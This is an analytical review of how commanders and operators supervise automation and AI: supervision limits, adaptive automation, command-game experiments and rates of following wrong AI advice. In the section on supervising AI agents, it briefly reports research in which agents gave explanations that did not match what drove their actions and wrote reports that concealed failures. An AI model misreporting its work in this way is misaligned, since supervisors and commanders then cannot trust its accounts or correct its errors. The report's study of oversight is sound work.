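Designers often hope to avoid the trade-off through transparency, by showing the human what the automation is doing and why. NASA slides recommend transparency to reduce the problems that follow a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped when automation controlled individual components. It did not produce the same benefit when automation carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to how an AI carries out tasks for a commander.

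### What people do with the attention they save

The usual argument for automating low-level work is that it frees commanders to think about larger questions. On this view, that may be worth losing track of details.

Research on driving suggests that the effect of automation depends on what people do with the attention they save. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers using automation were less aware than manual drivers when they turned to tasks unrelated to driving, but could become more aware when they had a reason to look for objects around them. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier literature as mixed on whether drivers look away more when driving is automated.

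Bainbridge reports an experiment closer to the commander's problem. Pilots in a simulator said they planned in less depth with an autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers thought the autopilot freed pilots to think during the emergency. Bainbridge presumed that pilots planned less in abnormal outside conditions because the autopilot was already dealing with them.

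An AI that flies the drones around a storm frees the commander to plan the search, but it may also keep the commander from thinking about the storm. That could matter an hour later, when the drones need fuel to get home.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An operator who no longer steers can look after more than one vehicle. Human–robot interaction researchers use two quantities to estimate how many. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before turning away again.

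Suppose an operator has just finished with vehicle A. Until A needs attention again, the operator can deal with as many other vehicles as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Adding A itself gives the formula:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 15 seconds, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 vehicles. After attending to one vehicle, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

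Suppose each interaction also includes 15 seconds of waiting, perhaps because the video is slow to load or because the operator needs time to work out what the vehicle has been doing. Each interaction then takes 30 seconds, and the operator can handle 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3 vehicles. That is two fewer than before, although the vehicles and the orders are the same.

The out-of-the-loop problem makes it unlikely that better executing AI will let one person command the very large force the formula seems to imply. By the formula, an operator with 15-second interactions could supervise 41 vehicles if each could manage alone for ten minutes. But more happens in ten minutes than in one, so the operator will need longer to catch up. If catching up and giving orders took a full minute, the number would be 11.

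In the first example, controlling five vehicles would also occupy the operator for every second of the mission, leaving a commander none of the time to think that automation was supposed to provide. With three vehicles and no waiting, the operator would be busy for 45 seconds of every 75 and could spend the other 30 on the overall plan.

Combat breaks most of the formula's assumptions:

- Vehicles need attention at evenly spaced times. In an ambush all five may need it at once, and at 15 seconds each the last one waits a full minute.
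- Neglect time stays constant. An enemy who moves quickly or jams the sensors can shorten it. If it drops from 60 seconds to 15, the operator can handle only two vehicles.
- Vehicles don't affect each other. In battle, moving one drone may leave a gap that another has to fill, so one interaction creates the need for the next.
- The operator always knows which vehicle needs help, fixes the problem at the first attempt and has nothing else to do.

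Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list ten difficulties for human supervisors in networked warfare, including information overload and coordinating decisions across a team. The formula includes neither of these, so five is best read as an upper limit for calm conditions.

One way around the limit is to give orders to a group rather than to each vehicle. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which pairs of people herd evasive software agents into a circle. Most beginners split the field, and each chased whichever agent had strayed farthest. This worked when the agents were few or slow, but pairs who relied on it were more likely to fail as the task got harder. Some pairs discovered that they could hold the whole herd in place by sweeping back and forth around it, and they reached nearly the best possible scores.

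These players moved the herding agents themselves and weren't commanding a friendly force, so the game doesn't test the formula. But it suggests that people can control more agents when they stop handling them one at a time. They may then know less about any single agent, which matters if that agent is about to fire.

### Automation that steps in when the human needs it

If too little automation overloads people and too much leaves them unaware, a natural answer is adaptive automation, which varies the amount. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) argues that many of automation's unexpected drawbacks arise because designers fix its type and level in advance.

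Raja Parasuraman, Keryn Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested such a system in *Adaptive automation for human supervision of multiple uninhabited vehicles* (2009). Participants ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with air and ground vehicles. They identified targets in pictures from the aircraft, planned routes for the ground vehicles, answered messages and watched for changes on the map. Some messages contained questions that tested their awareness of the situation.

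Participants in the experiment either identified targets by hand, had help from an automatic target recogniser throughout, or received that help only if they started missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of help improved awareness and change detection and reduced workload compared with manual control. The third condition, adaptive help, reduced workload and improved change detection more than constant help did.

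This is good evidence that well-timed help can work better than constant help. But the software took over one narrow task and did not decide where the vehicles should go. The experimenters could also measure performance continuously because they knew when each change on the map occurred. Nobody has that information in battle, so the system would have to estimate the commander's state in some other way.

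In an older study described in Bainbridge's paper, a computer took over decisions once one task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. The human must know which tasks the computer has taken, or each may leave a problem to the other. Bainbridge compares this to a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what.

People may also want control back just when a designer expects them to give it up. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let a computer make most of the assignments when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In another study, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

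### Supervising AI agents

Bainbridge's problem arises again with AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out long tasks in many steps. These agents are a clear example of executing AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising such agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires.

The evidence closest to a commander's situation comes from a study, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, in which experienced software developers supervised agents that wrote code. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They became distant from the code they had to review and found it hard to fix even simple problems. Experts also relied too much on agents in areas slightly outside their expertise, such as an unfamiliar programming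 language.

These shortcuts closely resemble Bainbridge's account of a supervisor who can't check a computer's decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But the plant operator's difficulty comes from watching a display on which very little happens, while the developers' comes from an agent that produces plans, explanations and records faster than anyone can read them. Many agents also ask for permission before they act, and users develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue": after one request after another, they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

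Agents' failures are also often hard to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave explanations that didn't match what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A commander who relies on an AI's own account of a mission could therefore be misinformed about what happened. This is worse than a broken autopilot in one respect, because a pilot can usually check the autopilot's behaviour against independent instruments.

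Tired supervisors may approve poor work, and if companies train new agents on that feedback, the next version may learn to produce more of it. Mitchell and colleagues raise this potential feedback loop, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

Their paper is a position paper based on other people's research, much of it self-reports and observations of people at work. It contains no experiment like Endsley and Kiris's, in which an agent fails and researchers time how long its supervisor takes to recover. Some of the research it cites isn't about supervision, such as early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The evidence that supervisors of agents take shortcuts is better than the evidence that months of supervising make them less capable.

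The same shortcuts would be more dangerous for a commander, who often cannot stop, check and undo a decision the way a developer can usually reread code and undo a change. But a commander may be able to see vehicles moving on a map and spot one going the wrong way without reading the AI's reasoning.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate pauses at important moments and help users regain awareness after an agent has worked alone. Organisations should rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. But pauses take time. In the five-vehicle example, a check that added 15 seconds to every interaction would reduce the number of vehicles to three, so a designer would have to reserve such checks for the few decisions that justify the delay.

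## What do experiments with simulated command games show?

Researchers study command in games because a real battle can't be repeated with different software. In a game, every participant can face the same enemy with the same forces while the experimenters change one thing, such as who steers. A finding is controlled if the experimenters assigned participants to different arrangements and compared the results. Other findings are observations of how some participants chose to behave, and that behaviour may be a result of doing badly rather than the cause.

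Parakh and Feigh's naval game resembles military command more than most of these games do, but unlike some games that look less like war, it doesn't vary who does the low-level work.

### How players respond to losing

Parakh and Feigh analysed data from 26 video gamers aged 18 to 39. After two practice games, each player commanded the carrier and its five aircraft in six scored games and earned between $15 and $25 depending on the results.

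In each game the player made up to seven allocations, with 30 seconds for each. The player's aircraft expired two minutes after launch. The enemy's aircraft started with reduced health but stayed in the game until shot down. The score was the damage to the enemy's carrier minus the damage to the player's own.

The two advisers, DefenseAI and OffenseAI, had learned by trial and error in a copy of the game with no human player. Each saw only its own region, and neither could weigh attack against defence, so that was left entirely to the player.

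Parakh and Feigh reduced each game's moves to one of six strategy labels. The first five run from the boldest to the most cautious.

| Label | How the player used the aircraft |
|---|---|
| S-0 | Mostly for attack |
| S-1 | Balanced; defenders launch late and a few at a time |
| S-2 | Balanced; defenders launch late in a batch, or immediately but a few at a time |
| S-3 | Balanced; defenders launch immediately in a batch |
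| S-4 | Mostly for defence |
| S-5 | Erratic; defenders launch when there is no enemy to meet |

For the balanced strategies, the study also recorded whether the attack came early or late. S-1 tended to score best, but DefenseAI's advice amounted to S-3. OffenseAI favoured an early attack, though timing mattered less.

Players who had put most of their aircraft into attack, or had launched their defenders immediately in a batch, often tried a different approach after losing with a score of zero. Those who had concentrated on defence mostly kept the same approach, whether they won or lost.

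Players also became more cautious, but this was clear only after heavy defeats. Parakh and Feigh found a statistically significant difference in the next game's strategy between games that ended at −4 or worse and games that ended at +4 or better (p = 0.043). The difference was not significant with cut-offs of −1 and +1 (p = 0.135).

After a loss, many players changed the timing of their attack but kept the same defensive strategy, even though the strategy mattered more. Players who lost after attacking early often attacked late in the next game, whereas players who won tended to keep their timing.

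Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. Players saw their score only after a series of connected decisions, on which two advisers had advised them, and they struggled to work out which decision had led to their loss. Researchers who train AI by trial and error call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

The evidence that players made the wrong correction is stronger than the evidence that they blamed the wrong adviser. Parakh and Feigh asked players about each adviser's mistakes but did not analyse the answers, so they inferred blame from the moves. Attack and defence also draw on the same five aircraft, so an aircraft held back from attacking can still defend. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players held attackers back because they thought their defence was too thin. If so, these players correctly identified the defence as the problem but chose a weak remedy.

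Automating the low-level work may make such mistakes more likely. A player who loses has to work out whether the fault lay in their own allocation, either of two sets of advice, or the software that flew the aircraft and picked the targets on its own. If they had aimed the aircraft themselves, they would at least know whether the aiming had gone badly.

### What the naval game cannot separate

The naval game can't test that idea, because every player delegated the aircraft's movement and targeting. Without a group that controlled the aircraft by hand, the study can't show how delegation affected players' scores, awareness or willingness to follow advice. People might make the same mistakes after a loss if they flew every aircraft themselves.

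The advisers were also poorly trained in the easy games and fully trained in the medium and hard ones, so players received the worst advice in the games they were most likely to win. Players could reasonably have learned that the advice made little difference, and the study can't separate a reaction to bad advice from a reaction to a weak enemy.

The order of the games causes a similar problem for the main result. Hard games produced most of the bad scores, and the game after a hard one was always easier. A player who changed strategy after a bad defeat may therefore have been responding to the weaker enemy in the next game rather than to the defeat.

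The shift towards caution has another possible explanation. A player at the bold end of the scale can only move towards caution. If bold players lost more heavily, some would become more cautious even if they picked their next strategy at random.

The sample is small, and some of the analyses use only part of it. The published standard errors imply that the main analysis of attack timing uses about 27 pairs of consecutive games. It models the number of changes, and Parakh and Feigh describe no correction for how many players initially used each timing. If most of the losers had attacked early, early attackers would account for most of the changes even if they were no more likely to change than anyone else.

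Roughly half of the players also saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score measured how strongly the software favoured its chosen action, not how likely the action was to work. Parakh and Feigh pooled the players who saw the score with those who did not, so their results don't show whether it helped. They also don't report how often players accepted each recommendation, which would be the most useful figure for studying over-reliance.

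A better test would keep the advisers and the enemy the same and randomly assign players to aim by hand, set a targeting rule or leave targeting to the software. Nobody seems to have run this test with the naval game, but psychologists have run a similar one with simulated fire engines.

### Does doing the work distract from strategy?

Claydon, James and colleagues (2023), in *The role of framing, agency and uncertainty in a focus-divide dilemma*, asked people to park a virtual fire truck before they knew which of two houses would catch fire. If the houses are close together, the truck should wait midway between them, because it can reach either in time. If they are far apart, the truck can reach neither in time from the middle, so it should park beside one house, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of being in the right place. A commander who positions a reserve before the enemy attacks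 faces much the same choice.

People had done badly at earlier versions of this problem. In one, they chose where to stand before throwing a beanbag into one of two hoops, and most failed to change their position sensibly as the hoops moved apart. In another study, people given extra motivation carried out the task more carefully but kept the same poor strategy. Claydon and colleagues suspected that people who have to do the work themselves pay too little attention to strategy. They could test this with the fire truck by having some participants drive it and having the software drive it for others.

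The experiments measured how far participants adjusted the parking position to the distance between the houses, on a scale from 0 (no sensible adjustment) to 1 (perfect adjustment). In the first comparison, 30 participants drove the truck left or right by pressing a key, while 30 from an earlier experiment had watched it drive itself. The drivers scored 0.02 lower than the watchers. In a larger online experiment with 126 participants, driving was harder because drivers had to steer down and then across by clicking on four buttons. They scored 0.04 lower. Both differences could be due to chance.

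This controlled test neither supports nor refutes the claim that delegating execution frees people to think about strategy. In the online experiment, the plausible range for the effect of driving ran from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.10. Participants' average adjustment was about 0.4, so driving may have reduced it by almost half. Claydon and colleagues also point out that even their harder driving task was much simpler than throwing a beanbag.

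The participants also never had to drive and plan at the same time, because they parked first and drove afterwards. The experiment therefore left out what is probably the main reason to delegate, which is that a commander who steers a drone by hand has less time to think about the other four.

The truck's predictability had a clearer effect. For some participants the truck always moved at the same speed, while for others its speed varied from one fire to the next. In the online experiment, the unpredictable truck reduced adjustment by 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.28. The best parking places were the same in both cases, so participants were worse at finding them when the truck was unpredictable. In the two earlier experiments, people who started with the predictable truck also did better when they moved on to the unpredictable one, although some of this may have come from practice.

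If this carries over to military systems, a commander may allocate forces better with software that performs consistently than with software whose performance varies, even if the two are equally good on average. Training commanders on a predictable version first would also make sense.

### Micromanagement

Participants in the fire-truck game couldn't choose whether to drive. When commanders can choose, some take over work that the software would have done, and military researchers often complain about this.

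*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a game in which a person and an AI each flew an aircraft over a map dotted with unknown targets. The pair had four minutes to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons they carried. They could tell whether a target was hostile from a safe distance, but had to fly within range of its weapon to identify the weapon. The AI followed fixed rules and had three modes. In "auto" it set its own priorities. In "priorities" the person told it which part of the map to search and whether to look for weapons, and the AI worked out the route. In "override" the person sent it to a particular point or told it to stop.

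The 60 participants spent more than 70 per cent of the time in "priorities", which is close to how a commander would delegate. A few never gave the AI a command in four rounds. Seven others directed it from point to point while neglecting their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or lost the round.

Nobody assigned the seven micromanagers to micromanage, so it is unclear why they struggled. Constant steering may have overwhelmed them, or they may have taken control because they were already struggling. Across all participants, the level of control had no significant effect on the team's score. These results suggest that extreme micromanagement is risky when the commander has other work to do, but they provide little evidence about whether moderate intervention helps or harms.

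The controlled part of the experiment compared three kinds of preparation. One group read a six-page description of the AI, another practised with it for a round, and a third received only basic instructions. Those who read the description took direct control more often than the others and used "auto" less. Those who had practised used "auto" more, especially in the first two rounds. Six participants from the other groups said they avoided "auto" because they didn't understand it and would not risk experimenting during a scored round.

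Average scores hardly differed between the groups, but readers tended to give the AI all the dangerous work because they had learned that weapons did less damage to its aircraft than to their own. A player who did this typically scored about 1,300 points, 600 for identifying every target and 700 for finishing unharmed. The best players earned more by sharing the danger with the AI and finishing early. Delegating according to each side's strengths was sensible and safe, but it kept many readers from finding a better strategy.

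Taking over can sometimes help. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people command up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag. The players could call plays from a playbook or steer robots by setting points for them to visit. In the first of three experiments, calling plays helped players win more often and faster when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, players did best when they could both call plays and steer by hand, although this increased their workload slightly.

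The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether the player could give it to one robot or to several. Flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots but not with eight, probably because choosing how to give an order takes effort and a player with eight robots has little attention left for it. That would be consistent with the limits on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

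The results from RoboFlag and the wingman game are compatible. Being able to steer by hand helps a commander when a play doesn't fit the situation, but steering hurts performance when the commander has too much else to do. The RoboFlag result is stronger evidence because the experimenters decided which tools each player had.

Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports on a conference panel about a DARPA and Army programme that simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of autonomous drones and ground robots. One panellist said that the soldiers in charge "constantly want to interrupt" the robots.

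The panellists gave three reasons why this is harmful. An AI that waits for a human to approve each shot will lose to one that doesn't. It also can't act if jamming cuts the link to the human, and sending enough video for an informed decision requires a better link than is usually available on a battlefield. Finally, if humans direct every move, the AI can use only tactics that humans would think of, whereas an AI that practises in thousands or millions of simulated fights sometimes discovers better ones.

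The article gives no figures for how often soldiers interrupted or what happened when they did. Some interruptions may have prevented mistakes. The panellists describe under-reliance, but without knowing whether the AI was right, nobody can distinguish that from appropriate override.

The argument about surprising tactics can also support interrupting the robots. According to the article, most of the strange tactics that an AI tries don't work. Training is supposed to remove these, but a soldier who sees the robots do something odd has only a few seconds to decide whether it is a clever trick or a fault. Interrupting will sometimes ruin a clever trick, but it may still be a reasonable policy if faults are common or serious.

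Most participants in the wingman game did not change the AI's route, which also gives some reason to doubt that micromanagement is universal. But they were university students and staff playing for a small payment, and soldiers who expect to be held responsible for what a weapon does may well be less willing to leave the route unchanged.

### Deciding with advice or guiding from above

Almost none of these games compare an AI that advises with an AI that acts, but one inventory game does. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants manage stock for a shop. In each period somebody had to decide how much to order. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. Deliveries took time, and in one of the three scenarios some orders never arrived.

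Each participant played under three arrangements, with the scenarios in random order. In one, a standard stock-control formula recommended an order and the participant decided. In another, a language model used the formula's answer to make and explain its own recommendation, and the participant still decided. In the last, the language model placed the orders itself, and the game paused every four periods so the participant could guide it in ordinary words. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the language model without any human.

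| Who decides each order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Human, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model alone | 0.482 |
| Human, advised by the language model | 0.534 |

In a controlled experiment with preregistered hypotheses, Baek and colleagues found that people did significantly better when the language model advised them than when it acted under their guidance. The average with human guidance was slightly below that of the language model alone, but the margins of error overlap, so guidance may have made no difference.

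The missing deliveries may explain this result. The formula kept counting lost orders as on their way, so it ordered too little. The language model sometimes failed to detect the losses. Participants who made the decisions themselves could see that the goods had not come and order more at once. Under the guidance arrangement, a participant who noticed this might have to wait for the next pause, and then had to explain the problem in a way that would change what the model did.

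A commander who gives new instructions every few minutes to an AI carrying out the tasks would have the same difficulty. The commander may understand the situation better than the AI but be unable to use that knowledge in time.

The experiment does not show that humans should always make the detailed decisions. Participants managed only one product at a time and had no other tasks, so considering every order did not take attention away from other work. If each had been responsible for 50 products, guiding the model might have worked much better than deciding everything. The arrangements also differed in several ways at once, including how often the human could intervene and whether they typed a number or a sentence. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better models, or more frequent and structured guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap.

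Baek and colleagues also tried to find out whether advice made individuals better or merely gave weak players something to copy. If weak players follow the AI and strong ones ignore it, the average rises even though nobody outperforms both the AI and their own unaided play. No participant played the same scenario both with and without the language model, so the researchers compared groups. For example, if 70 per cent of people would score 50 or less by using the better of their own judgement and the AI's, but only 40 per cent do so when they work with the AI, at least 30 per cent must have gained from working together.

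This method gave estimates that at least 60, 30 and 36 per cent of people gained in the three scenarios. The two smaller figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method uses the largest gap between two groups, which can never be less than zero, and with about 20 people in each group some gap will appear by chance. In the scenario with the 30 per cent figure, the average effect was slightly negative.

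### When a staff plans with AI

Real commanders work with a staff, and the U.S. Army War College has watched staff officers use AI in its exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 game built around the Army's command in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of problems in earlier experiments, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

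Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes of play to realise this. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The player's remark illustrates automation bias because it came after the team had found the flaw. But they call their evidence anecdotal, and they describe no comparison team that planned the same operation without AI. Such a comparison matters because staffs also get attached to bad plans written by humans.

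In another exercise that month, Army strategists drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first suggestion, so they were willing to depart from it. But neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations.

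That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The students missed Taiwan as well, and the scenario did not mention it. In this exercise, one system failed to fill a gap in its users' thinking, which is a warning for anyone who expects an AI adviser to do so. The exercise can't show what such systems can do in principle, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time.

Together, the staff games and the swarm simulations might suggest that soldiers trust AI too much when it advises them and too little when it acts. But they involved different people doing different tasks with different software, and none of the controlled experiments tested the idea. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that a written plan can look sensible until someone checks it against the supply figures, while a robot that turns the wrong way is visible on the map at once.

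### What the games leave out

Games have fixed rules that an AI can learn to exploit. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* describes software commanders that beat both human players and standard military doctrine in simulated battles. It also cites a study that compared ten games with ten real command tasks and found them very different, mostly because the games' rules don't change. The software in the swarm simulations also benefited from fixed rules. Soldiers who interrupt an AI will look worse in a simulation whose exact rules it has practised under than in a place it has never seen.

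The stakes are also low, since the worst decision in the naval game cost a player a few dollars. Someone who decides whether real people live or die may check the AI's work more carefully, or may follow the AI more closely to be able to justify the decision afterwards. The experiments don't show which is more common.

In most of these games, a bad decision also hurts only the player, whereas a commander's bad decisions mainly hurt others. Claydon and colleagues cite a review of 71 studies which found that people tend to take more risks for others than for themselves. If this holds for commanders, the caution players of the naval game showed after heavy losses may be a poor guide to how officers would react.

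The games were also too short to show how fatigue affects reliance on AI. A session of the naval game took little more than an hour, including the questionnaires, and a round with the AI wingman lasted four minutes. A commander on the third night of an operation might let the software do more because checking it has become too tiring. The sessions also left no time for skills to fade, for supervisors to get bored, or for people to develop the kind of trust that grows over weeks in which nothing goes wrong.

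Finally, most players have no superior and no subordinates, whereas a real commander works within a superior's intent, receives the AI's output through a staff and gives orders to people who may object. This could protect against over-reliance, since several people have a chance to notice a mistake, as eventually happened in the War College game. But it could also make over-reliance worse if the commander is the one who trusts the AI. The player who said the machine had approved the plan was one member of a team that already knew about the flaw. The others might have found it much harder to disagree if their commander had said it.

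## How often do people follow wrong AI advice in military tasks?

The War College team's defence of a flawed AI plan was a single mistake in one game. Researchers need many decisions with known right answers to measure how often people follow wrong AI advice. Published figures for military tasks range from 4 per cent to well over half, partly because researchers used different denominators.

### First answer, advice, final answer

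The usual experiment has three steps. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. The experimenters know the truth and decide in advance when the advice will be wrong. If there are only two possible answers, each round falls into one of four cases:

| First answer | Advice | If the person switches | If the person doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
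| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | A new mistake | Nothing to learn about reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | A lucky correction | The advice confirms a mistake |

Only the first row is a clean test of over-reliance, because it is the only case in which wrong advice can pull someone away from a right answer. Researchers often divide by a larger number of rounds, which lowers the reported rate. Suppose a participant plays 100 rounds, the advice is wrong in 50 of them, and the participant's first answer is right in 35 of those 50. If the participant switches to the wrong advice in 14 of those 35 rounds, the same behaviour can be reported as 40 per cent of the rounds that tested over-reliance, 28 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice or 14 per cent of all rounds.

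This method measures errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output. For example, an air-defence operator might fire at an airliner because the software labelled it hostile. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an operator lets through a missile that the software never flagged. Experiments with this three-step design can't detect errors of omission, because every round shows the participant something and asks about it.

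### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

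Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, at random, it would have contradicted about half of their first answers, however skilled they were. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they changed their answer in roughly 46 per cent of the rounds where the advice contradicted it.

Horowitz and Kahn's best-known result is that people with an intermediate level of AI background were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background and fitted a curve relating it to switching. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with no background, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people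 who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, complete beginners distrust the AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

The curve is least reliable for high scores. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86. The published coefficients imply that the 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, which no participant reached. At 0.86 the curve gives about 19 per cent, so the fall among actual participants was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

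A second problem is that the curve counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows that people with middling knowledge were the most easily swayed but not that they were the most often misled. The study also found that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people judge when to follow its advice.

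These participants' reliance on the AI may also have been reasonable. In practice, with no time limit and the whole aircraft visible, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5, when random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task and hears that an algorithm has had "extensive testing and training" has a good reason to follow it, and nothing in the experiment revealed that the algorithm was wrong half the time. Participants who did better in practice changed their minds less often after AI advice. Those with no right answers in practice did so over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

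### Cadets at West Point

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They are also too low, because the total number of trials appears to include those in which the AI was right.

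Kahn and colleagues' totals include all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just those where the advice was wrong. Each person played five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9) and the 702 civilians 1,560. The paper's totals are 516 and 1,592. They would have been about half as large if the paper had counted only the rounds with wrong advice, or only those in which the AI contradicted the first answer.

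| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Statistical model's estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows agree closely, although Kahn and colleagues calculated the final one with a model that also took account of age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. So 8 and 18 per cent are better estimates than 4 and 9 per cent of how often people follow wrong advice.

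Even these figures probably understate people's susceptibility to wrong advice, because it couldn't mislead anyone whose first answer was already wrong. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about 10 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about 35 per cent. This rough estimate suggests that the gap between the groups is wider than in the published figures.

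The same denominator is a more serious problem for the paper's other main finding. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45 per cent of trials (229 for the cadets, 718 for the civilians), and conclude that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the cadets should have received correct AI advice only about 258 times, so 229 rejections would mean they rejected nearly nine-tenths of it.

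A likelier explanation is that the count of 229 includes everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. With 77 per cent accuracy, about 199 of the cadets' 258 first answers would have agreed with the advice, so those cadets had nothing to reject. Perhaps 30 of the 229 were real refusals. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The published counts therefore don't show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the two groups were equally averse.

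The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made cadets better calibrated, but concede that they can't prove it. Their model gives little support to the role of AI training, since AI background had no detectable effect on who followed wrong advice. The cadets may instead have tried harder or been better at recognising aircraft. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

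The two surveys also took place three years apart, the civilians' in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point holds for people's ability to do the task, but as chatbots became common, people could easily have become more or less willing to believe an AI. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

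Finally, cadets are students who may become commanders, but they did not command anything in the study. It can't show how an officer with 15 years' experience and a staff would respond.

### Decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred to the AI much more often. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, then took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, and each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

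The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

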